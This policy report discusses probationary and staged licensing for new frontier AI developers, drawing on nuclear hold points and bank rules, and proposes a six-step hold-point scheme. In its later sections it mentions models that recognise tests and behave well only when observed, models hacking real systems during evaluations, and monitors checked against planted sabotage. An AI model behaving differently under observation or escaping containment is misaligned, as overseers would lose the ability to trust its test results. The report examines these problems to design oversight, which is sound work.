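# Probationary, staged and scope-limited licences for new frontier AI developers

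## What is a probationary licence for a new AI developer?

A probationary licence lets a company begin a risky activity within narrow limits, which are widened as the company shows that it can manage the risks. Young drivers and new banks already operate under similar arrangements. A government could in principle do the same for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. As of December 2026, no government appears to issue such a licence to AI developers. The available material is limited to practice in other industries, proposals for licensing AI in general, and extrapolation from both.

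A regulator that licenses companies wants to know what accidents they have had, what inspectors found, and how managers behaved when something went wrong. An *established developer*, which has already trained and released several frontier models under outside scrutiny, can supply some of this record. A *new developer* is starting to build such models and has little or no record of handling their risks. The regulator can refuse it a licence, but then the company never builds the record it needs to qualify. The regulator can also take the company's promises on trust, or allow it limited activity and monitor what it does.

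This report uses four terms for licences, all of which can apply to the same licence. An *operator licence* permits an organisation to carry on an activity, such as running a taxi firm, whereas a product approval covers a single product, such as the roadworthiness certificate for one taxi. A *provisional licence* expires on a set date unless the holder qualifies for a full one, as a new teacher's first certificate does in many US states. A *staged licence* permits more activity each time the holder passes a defined step, as when a teenager may drive first with an adult in the next seat, then alone but not late at night, and then without restriction. A *scope-limited licence* restricts the size or kind of activity, like a motorcycle licence that covers only small engines.

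Staged licences for large projects often contain *hold points*, steps that the licence holder may not go past until the regulator releases the hold. The *release criteria* are the evidence and conditions, fixed in advance, that the regulator requires before doing so. The evidence may be a *safety case*, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

A regulator deciding whether to license a newcomer can make two errors. *Blocked entry* is keeping out a newcomer that would have operated safely. *Lax approval* is licensing, or continuing to license, a newcomer that is not fit to operate. Some invented numbers show how a restricted licence changes the trade-off between them. Suppose lax approval does society 50 times as much harm as blocked entry. To minimise expected harm, a regulator should license a newcomer only if the probability that it is fit exceeds 50/51,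 or about 98 per cent. Nobody can be that sure of a company with no record. Now suppose that a restricted licence cuts the harm an unfit company can do to a tenth and halves the benefit from a fit one. The ratio of harm to benefit falls from 50 to 10, so the required probability falls to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

So restrictions are worthwhile only where they reduce the possible harm by a larger factor than they reduce the benefit. Watching the company also raises or lowers the estimate of its fitness, which may matter more than the restrictions themselves. But good conduct under tight limits is mainly evidence of how the company behaves under tight limits. I think the hardest question for any such scheme is how well that conduct predicts what the company will do with ten times the computing power.

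### How a frontier model is made

The steps of production are the natural places to attach licence conditions. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides them into hardware, training and deployment. The developer first obtains a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

The developer then trains the model, which begins as random numbers and acquires its abilities by processing enormous quantities of data. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. In *post-training*, the developer shapes its behaviour and improves its skills, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Engineers measure the scale of training as *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. The figure of 10^25 FLOP,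 which recurs in laws and proposals, is ten trillion trillion operations.

Before a company releases a model, its own staff may use it, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is called *internal deployment*. After release, the company can withdraw the model if it is available only through the company's own website or programming interface. It cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone may have copied and altered them.

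A licence that covered only release would miss risks that arise earlier. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured cluster before its developer applies to deploy it. Internal deployment raises a similar worry. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted insufficient controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements.

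### Who has proposed licensing frontier AI

The idea entered mainstream policy debate in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why frontier models might need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models spread quickly. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a way to make companies comply. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, and would cover deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. The paper also listed practices that might eventually become standards, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations. This is an early form of staging, though it applies to models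 rather than to a company's standing with a regulator.

In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith then described three forms such a regime could take. The first is a single licence, obtained before development begins, with conditions the company must keep meeting through training and deployment. The second is a separate licence for each stage. In his example, Microsoft would hold one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. The third is a licence only for deployment, which the regulator would withhold if the training had been unsafe. Under all three, Smith wanted conditions on security, testing during and after training, and monitoring after release. He also thought the regulator's speed might be its most important feature.

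The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, offers a more detailed and much stricter design. It would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licences:

- A training licence, for any developer training a model above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant must submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second. The holder must track its hardware and check who its customers are.
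- An application licence, for developers building on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application significantly raises the model's capabilities.

The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal cases. A data centre at the compute threshold, running continuously at 10^17 operations per second, would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold. ControlAI's scheme would therefore cover facilities far too small for a frontier run, presumably to stop developers from avoiding it by splitting the work across several small sites.

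Under both Smith's and ControlAI's proposals, a company must prove the same things for its first licence as for later ones, regardless of how many models it has released. A probationary track would be an addition to both.

By 2026 much of the discussion had shifted from requiring permission in advance to giving regulators the power to stop deployment. In June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a policy framework under which large developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. An agency might then be able to bar a company from deploying further models until it had corrected a violation, such as a missing risk report or inadequate access for an evaluator. Under this framework a company could deploy unless the agency stopped it, whereas a licence would require approval first, a difference that matters a great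 deal when the regulator knows nothing about a new developer.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the same month. Khan (2026) goes through that blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and places it alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, followed over the summer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal that came out in November, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as the Department of Energy already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The strictness of the rules would depend on how dangerous the model is, so a new company with a dangerous model would face the top level from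 the start.

Also in November, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A scope-limited licence depends on this being true, because a regulator could do little to enforce the limits if it couldn't check whether a newcomer was staying inside them.

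### The case against licensing

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who worked for a time in the Trump administration's science office, criticised the federal government's new testing programme in a June 2026 essay, summarised by the AI education company SmarterX. He called the programme an involuntary licensing regime presented as voluntary. He proposed regulating laboratories instead of individual models, with government-certified auditors checking each laboratory against its own published safety framework. That seems a reasonable fit for a company with years of practice behind its framework. But a new developer would have written its framework before it had handled the risks, so the auditor could report only whether the company was keeping its own untested promises.

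Stout (2026) raises a more general objection about targeting in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*. He grants that AI is risky, as are electricity, aviation and pharmaceuticals, but argues that it matters where the risk arises and whether a proposed remedy addresses it there. His comparison also helps his opponents, since airlines and drug makers are among the most heavily licensed businesses. But he is right that "AI" is too broad a target, so a licence has to specify which activity it covers.

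Supporters of licensing also worry about competition. Smith warned that sprawling requirements could entrench a handful of powerful companies, and Anderljung and colleagues named both overregulation and moving too slowly as risks. A probationary scheme could both help and hurt competition. A cheap, narrow first licence may admit a company that could not initially meet the full requirements, but the extra conditions apply to firms that are trying to catch up and not to their established rivals.

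In the United States, a licence might also raise constitutional problems, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models and their outputs as speech. If the protection is strong, courts could treat a rule against publishing a model without permission as a prior restraint, which they presume to be unconstitutional. Conditions on security or data centre operation would probably be easier to defend than conditions on publishing weights.

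Another objection is that a licensing official can use discretion to favour friends and punish enemies, and a staged licence gives that official more opportunities to do so than a single yes-or-no decision would. Events in the United States in 2026 made this objection much less theoretical.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,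 or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for official approval before launching the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though it concedes that no single one does. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell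 which models it covered.

The think tank calls all this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That seems fair in substance but is less clear on the wording. Under the clause, that section of the order creates no licensing power, but the Commerce Department acted under export control law. The clause does not prevent officials from reaching the same result under other legal powers.

This arrangement is about as unhelpful to a new developer as licensing can get. It has the delay and uncertainty of a licence but no published release criteria, so a newcomer cannot learn what it would have to show. Anthropic and OpenAI at least had contacts in Washington, which a newcomer may lack. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It describes the Frontier Act and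 the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. The prospects for legislation are uncertain because any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute.

State law has gone further, but in a different direction. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as increasingly harmonised approaches to frontier models. SB 53 is a transparency law that requires developers to publish and report information, but they don't need permission to train or release a model.

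The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models by agreement with the companies and is not a regulator. The committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It also identified the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a gap. Its summary calls for targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The list does not include a licence, although targeted legislation could create one. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had described British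 AI law as patchy, with no single body to coordinate it.

The European Union has the most complete statute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and keep it secure. The provider does not need a licence, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Article 55(1)(c) also obliges providers to report serious incidents, but its scope is uncertain. LawAI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, observes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason. A scheme that widens a company's licence as its record grows would need a firmer reporting rule, because unreported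 incidents would make a company's record look better than it is.

### Small newcomers and new banks

AI rules that distinguish between companies tend to do so by size, with fewer requirements for smaller ones. Under SB 53, a *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A *large frontier developer* is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

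Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold for computing power and adds a financial test. It would cover a company that develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Imaginary company | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $700 million a year on research | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Outside |
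| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.2 billion a year on research | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million in AI revenue | Outside | Covered |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million in AI revenue | Large frontier developer, full duties | Covered |

In the first row, a start-up with no product and $700 million to spend could train a model well past what federal and state debates usually treat as the frontier, without being required to have a safety framework. SB 53 would require one only after a year of commercial success. Anthropic's proposed spending test closes part of this gap, and Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may be needed alongside the FLOP figure as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

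In banking, by contrast, American regulators impose extra conditions on a *de novo bank*, one with a new charter, in its first years and relax them later. They do this because untested managers are more likely to make serious mistakes, and depositors and the public insurance fund would bear much of the loss. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI, because if a new developer loses control of a dangerous model or lets someone steal it, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company.

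There are also strong reasons for leniency. Writing safety documents and hiring evaluators costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one. Small firms have also generally built less capable models. Regulators have few experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulating too broadly diverts those experts from the most worrying risks and discourages innovation in the wider economy.

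A developer can be new without being small. The case for leniency concerns firms that lack money and, usually, dangerous models, while the case for strictness concerns firms that lack a track record. A university spin-off with a modest model is both small and new, and a regulator can sensibly leave it alone. A company founded last year with several billion dollars from investors is new but not small. Revenue is a poor way to tell these companies apart, because a new company's revenue is low whatever it is building.

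Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, which applies to a company because of facts about the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power, rather than to each model because of facts about the model. Much of their case is against using training compute as the trigger for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, along with a smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at coding. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Post-training had meanwhile grown from about 1 per cent of a model's training compute to between 10 and 20 per cent, by the estimates they cite.

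Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, runs that failed and restarted, or the work of an earlier model that designed the new one. Different states might answer differently, and a company could arrange its accounts to stay just under the threshold. Companies could also manipulate a spending threshold, but auditors have centuries more experience checking financial accounts.

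An operator licence is entity-based, which has an advantage for newcomers that Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss at length. A new developer has no model to test, but it has, or should have, a security programme, a chain of command and a way of handling secrets, all of which an inspector can examine before the first training run starts. Their paper names similar concerns, including the protection of algorithmic secrets and sabotage by insiders. However, it takes no position on which duties a company should bear, and a high spending trigger would exempt many newcomers, just as a revenue threshold does. For probationary licensing, a regulator would want a trigger based on budgets or chip orders, so that it applies when a company plans a frontier run, and then terms that depend on the company's record.

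One of the optional safeguards against abuse of power in Anthropic's framework could conflict with probationary licences. It calls for "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", so that no developer is disadvantaged on grounds unrelated to its model's capabilities or evaluation record. Read literally, this would stop a regulator from setting stricter terms for a company because the company is new. After the summer of 2026, it is easy to see why a developer would want that protection. A legislature that wanted both the safeguard and probationary licences would have to name inexperience in the statute as a permitted ground for stricter terms, and define it tightly enough that officials could not apply it to a company just because they disliked it.

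## How would hold points tied to a model's capabilities work?

Nuclear regulators use hold points when a company builds a reactor and when it restarts one after a long shutdown. A restart is easier to follow because it has only a few steps.

### Restarting a reactor in Canada

After some decades in service, a Canadian power reactor needs refurbishment. The operator shuts it down for roughly three years, removes the fuel and replaces major components. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) controls the restart through four hold points, which it describes in *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*. The operator needs authorisation before it:

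1. loads fuel into the reactor;
2. ends the guaranteed shutdown state, in which a chain reaction cannot begin, and starts the reactor;
3. goes above 1 per cent of full power;
4. goes above 35 per cent of full power.

Each step adds hazard but also produces evidence that nobody could have had earlier. Engineers can inspect a pump in an empty reactor, but they can learn how the core behaves only once a chain reaction is running. They start at 1 per cent of full power because problems are less dangerous at that level.

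At the Darlington station in Ontario, CNSC staff and the operator, Ontario Power Generation, wrote a protocol for each reactor long before the company asked for a release. It listed what the company had to deliver and when. For every hold point, the company submits *completion assurance documentation*, its evidence that the required work is finished. CNSC staff check the documents and carry out their own inspections, covering the equipment and the people and procedures that will run the reactor. They then make a recommendation to the CNSC's chief regulatory operations officer, who decides on the Commission's behalf whether to release the hold point. Once the reactor has run steadily at full power, the company files a last set of documents covering the climb from 35 per cent.

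Unit 3 at the Bruce station, also in Ontario, reached the last hold point in 2026. Bruce Power asked on 16 March for permission to go above 35 per cent. On 2 June, CNSC staff completed an assessment that the company had met every prerequisite. The responsible officer, Ramzi Jammal (2026), removed the hold the same day, in four sentences, in *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 4*. The review took at most the 78 days between request and removal, and may have taken less if Bruce Power still had work to finish during that time.

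The letter could be short because the CNSC had fixed the list of prerequisites in advance, so Jammal only had to decide whether Bruce Power had met them. American AI developers had no such list in the summer of 2026.

Neither of these operators is a newcomer. Ontario Power Generation had already restarted three refurbished reactors at Darlington, yet it faced the same four hold points for the fourth. In Canada, hold points depend on the reactor's condition, and an operator's good record does not remove them. An AI licence that copied this approach would treat new and established developers alike, as Anthropic's proposed safeguard on equal standards requires. A probationary licence would also have to distinguish between them, and British practice suggests how.

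### Hold points with and without legal force

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can stop a project in two ways. It explains both to its inspectors in *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023).

*Primary powers* come from statute, and ignoring one is an offence. Every nuclear site licence carries the same 36 conditions, and several of them allow ONR to forbid the next step until it has given formal consent. Condition 21 covers commissioning, the testing that brings a plant into use (ONR, *LC21*). It requires the company to divide commissioning into stages where appropriate, and if ONR specifies, the company needs its consent to move from one stage to the next. The company must also appoint qualified people to witness and assess the tests, and must consider a report on the completed stage before normal operation begins.

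*Derived powers* come from the company's own procedures, in which it commits not to go past certain points until ONR agrees. ONR then acts through those procedures. These powers have no statutory basis. ONR likes them because they are flexible. The company can update its procedures as circumstances change, and ONR can release a hold on less significant activities by email or in the minutes of a meeting. The informal system works partly because ONR considers using its primary powers if a company breaks its commitments.

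ONR usually advises companies to allow three months for a decision, depending on the scope and quality of the submission. The company's safety committee has to consider the case first. ONR may occasionally accept a mature draft so that its specialists can read ahead. It gives no feedback until the formal version arrives, to avoid shaping a case it must later judge. For unusually contentious decisions, two senior colleagues give written opinions, normally within five working days, and may not discuss the case with each other beforehand.

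Some hold points come years before any radioactive material is on the site. At a new British plant, there is typically one before the first structural concrete is poured. Canada has set three for the construction of a small reactor at Darlington, according to CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for new reactor facilities*: before the company lays the foundation, before it installs the pressure vessel, and before it tests the assembled systems without fuel.

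ONR's reason is that early work can close off safer options. British operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and cost counts in judging what is practicable. Once a company has poured concrete around a poor layout, it can argue that moving a wall would cost more than the extra safety is worth. ONR calls this a "reverse" risk argument, and a hold point before the pour prevents it. If an inspector objected to an AI developer's cluster security or training methods after the developer had spent $300 million on a training run, the developer would similarly argue that starting again was disproportionate.

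ONR also warns inspectors about companies that divide a project into many small proposals, each too minor to need permission. AI developers could do this quite easily by splitting one large round of post-training into a dozen modest updates. A hold point would therefore have to be based on the total change since the last release.

### What changes for a newcomer

ONR adjusts its scrutiny to the company as well as to the hazard. Inspectors deciding how to control an activity should consider the company's regulatory history and the activity's novelty and complexity. If the activity continues a series that ONR has already permitted, an inspection may be enough without a full technical assessment, but a new company has no such series and no regulatory history.

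A new company also has to practise before it is licensed. In *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR describes *shadow working*, a period in which an applicant follows its management procedures as though it already held a licence, while ONR reviews how well those procedures work. Shadow working is usually most needed when the applicant is a new company or is taking over another operator's site. An existing operator that adds an installation to its own site may not need it, because ONR already knows how the company works.

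ONR doesn't expect a company to be fully set up when it applies. Only eight of the 36 licence conditions require working arrangements at that point. The company must have more in place when ONR grants the licence, and can develop the rest before it starts the activities they govern. A start-up can therefore apply with a core of competent people and a credible plan for hiring the others. This phasing probably does more than any other part of the British system to prevent new companies from being shut out.

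A new AI developer would face more hold points at first. An established developer might go from the start of training to internal deployment on its own checks, reporting the results, while a newcomer would need the regulator's permission to continue at several points in between. The newcomer's hold points should also have statutory force, because a derived power depends on the developer's own rulebook, which a newcomer may have only just written. This would be stricter than British nuclear practice, since ONR expects to use both kinds of power even at a new site. The newcomer would also need fuller evidence at each hold point, because it cannot point to how its earlier models behaved.

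Shadow working carries over well to AI. Before the first large run, the regulator could ask a newcomer to train a small, harmless model and take it through every hold point, with a staged incident along the way. The rehearsal would use little computing power and would show whether an alarm at three in the morning reaches somebody with the authority to stop a run.

### A possible sequence for AI developers

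The sequence of six hold points below is extrapolated from nuclear practice, and no regulator has adopted it. The deadlines are rough estimates of how long each review needs.

A *danger threshold* here means an ability that could lead to severe, widespread harm without strong safeguards. Companies already define such thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. The classification requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

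| Hold point | Capability that triggers it | Release criteria | Who decides, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Forecasts from smaller runs put the finished model at or near a danger threshold | Secure storage for the weights; no live internet access; a tested shutdown; a list of results that would stop the run | Regulator, within 60 days, while the developer is still assembling its chips |
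| Checkpoints during the run | Interim tests reach a warning level below the danger threshold, or exceed the forecast by an agreed margin | An explanation of any surprise; working safeguards for the next level; no unresolved escape from containment | Inspector assigned to the company, within 5 working days |
| Internal deployment | The model can carry out long tasks with the company's tools and little supervision | Tests as long and varied as real use; monitoring of every session; a small group of named users | Regulator, within 30 days |
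| Use for AI research | The model can complete research tasks that take the company's own staff several days | An elapsed waiting period; a satisfactory record in other internal use; human review of changes to training code; proof that monitors catch planted sabotage | Regulator, within 45 days, during the waiting period |
| Limited release | The model gives substantial help with a dangerous task, such as hacking | Safeguards that withstand attack by outside testers; identified customers; the ability to withdraw the model | Regulator, on an independent evaluator's report, within 30 days |
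| General release | The same capability, now available to anyone | Few serious incidents in limited release, all of them corrected; safeguards that work at larger scale | Regulator, within 30 days |

A model that reached none of these capabilities would not be stopped at any hold point. This matters for small newcomers, most of which will never build a model near a danger threshold.

At the first hold point there is no model to test, so the trigger has to be a forecast. OpenAI, for example, published an assessment that Astra might reach the Critical level, and later concluded that it did. A regulator could require a hold as soon as a developer says a model might reach that level. But a new developer has little practice at forecasting and a financial reason to underestimate its model's capabilities, so the licence would probably also need a computing-power threshold in case the forecast is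 too low.

Checkpoints during training should be relatively cheap because engineers can save the model's weights, stop, and resume later from the same point. The main cost of waiting is idle chips, which is why the deadline is short. The warning level has to be well below the danger threshold because a model may improve a good deal between tests.

Use for AI research comes after other internal use because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successor, or help build the successor faster than anyone can check it. The boundary between the two kinds of use would be hard to police. Fixing a bug in a billing system is clearly not AI research and designing a better training algorithm clearly is, but much of a developer's daily work, such as cleaning data or speeding up a cluster, lies in between. One workable rule would treat any change to code that the company uses to train or test models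 as AI research. This would be too broad in places, but an inspector could check compliance from the company's records.

The licence must also specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. At the checkpoints and at limited release, where the developer can still stop or withdraw the model, the hold could lapse automatically. At the other four hold points it should remain, and the applicant should have the right to ask a court to order a decision. ONR's system has elements of both approaches. ONR cannot allow a primary hold point to lapse, but for some derived hold points it only acknowledges a proposal and the company may go ahead. A company that is refused a site licence has no statutory right of appeal and can only seek a review of the process or apply to the courts. After the events of 2026, a new AI developer in the United States would want an appeal on the merits.

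### The gates companies already have

The largest AI companies already apply a similar sequence to themselves. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

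OpenAI has also held back training. The analyst firm Constellation Research, in *OpenAI*, quoted the company's account of pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. This is close to the first hold point in the table. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

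There is some evidence that these gates stop models. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, regards this as limited evidence that the committee is doing its job. The two requests are more evidence than a new developer could offer, though they don't prove that the committee would stand up to a determined management.

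From November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. It has also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, put off the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

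Fourteen days is enough time to run tests and read the logs of ordinary internal use, but not to repair a serious fault and confirm the repair. Unlike a waiting period, which ends after a set time regardless of what anyone has learned, a hold point ends only when the evidence meets the criteria. The table combines the two, so that the wait provides time to collect evidence and the criteria determine whether it is sufficient.

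Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to cover the same areas, with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If he is right, no series of weeks-long hold points will be enough, whoever sets them. Hold points let people find faults in a particular project, but they give researchers only a little more time to solve the general problem of making powerful AI safe.

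All these company gates resemble ONR's derived powers but have much less legal backing. The company writes the rule, judges whether it has complied, and can change the rule. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risk, a voluntary framework. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but a regulator could not treat the document as a fixed set of release criteria. California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal force, but only for large developers, so a newcomer without revenue may have neither such a document nor a legal duty to follow one.

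### Where a model differs from a reactor

Operators continuously measure a reactor's power, which is the same quantity the licence limits, so when the instruments show 34 per cent, everyone agrees that the reactor is below 35 per cent.

The nearest equivalent for a language model is *perplexity*, a measure of how well it predicts text, which engineers can track throughout pretraining. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached limits that would apply to all developers. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal does not specify the first threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org. Perplexity would be harder to dispute than most test scores, but it measures general skill, and two models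 with the same perplexity can have quite different abilities after post-training. A regulator could use it to decide when to examine a model closely, but would need other tests to find out whether the model could, for example, hack a bank.

To know when a model has reached a hold point, the regulator depends on tests of specific abilities, which reveal only what the testers manage to draw out of the model. A better prompt or a new software tool may draw out more a month later. A result above the threshold is therefore strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a result below it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Tests hardly exist for some dangers. OpenAI estimates risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. The regulator would therefore have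 no reliable way to measure whether a model had reached a hold point for manipulative ability.

Tests also tend to be shorter and tidier than real work. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a few staff a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of the episode, concludes that a test is most useful when it matches the kind and length of work a model will do in deployment. ONR has a similar concern about reactors, and asks companies to identify in advance which safety features they cannot demonstrate until radioactive material is present. Internal deployment of an AI model therefore has to be partly a test, with few users and close monitoring, because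 some failures will not appear anywhere else.

Even a realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, which could mean 10,000 failures a day in a model used a million times a day. The developer would need about three million clean trials to lower that limit to one in a million, and the result would hold only if the model behaved in the trials as it does in use.

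That last condition may not hold, because a model, unlike a reactor, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and could behave differently as a result. If a model has recognised the test, a clean result could mean either that it behaves well generally or that it behaves well only when it expects to be observed. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI has worked on a partial remedy called Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversations to predict how a model will behave after launch. The news digest AI Brief (2026) reports that the work covered about 1.3 million conversations and made models less likely to recognise an evaluation. The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so about half had larger errors. If a licence allowed one serious failure in 100,000 conversations, a regulator would be unwise to accept a prediction of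 exactly that rate, and might ask for one in 300,000 instead.

Testing a model is in one respect more hazardous than testing an empty reactor, because the test itself can give the model a chance to do harm. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have hacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Nuclear engineers deal with a similar problem by commissioning first without radioactive material, then with traces of it, and only then at full activity. A regulator could ask for AI tests to be staged in the same way, starting with simulated tools and networks, then moving to a sealed copy of a real system, and then to narrow access to the live one. OpenAI's simulation work already includes coding tasks with simulated tools. The first hold point would have to cover the testing arrangements as well as the training.

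Release criteria can also go out of date. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework, which defined its danger thresholds, in December 2023. Less than three years later, the company considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Canada can use the same four steps from one reactor to the next because the physics does not change. An AI regulator would have to revise its criteria, perhaps every year, while protecting any developer that had already started a run under the old ones. It could freeze the criteria when a run begins and change them only in response to a documented new danger.

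### The cost of waiting and the cost of a weak pass

Three months is a long time in the AI industry. OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and explaining the safeguards for Astra by 1 September. Six consecutive three-month reviews would take 18 months, and by then a newcomer's model would be several generations behind.

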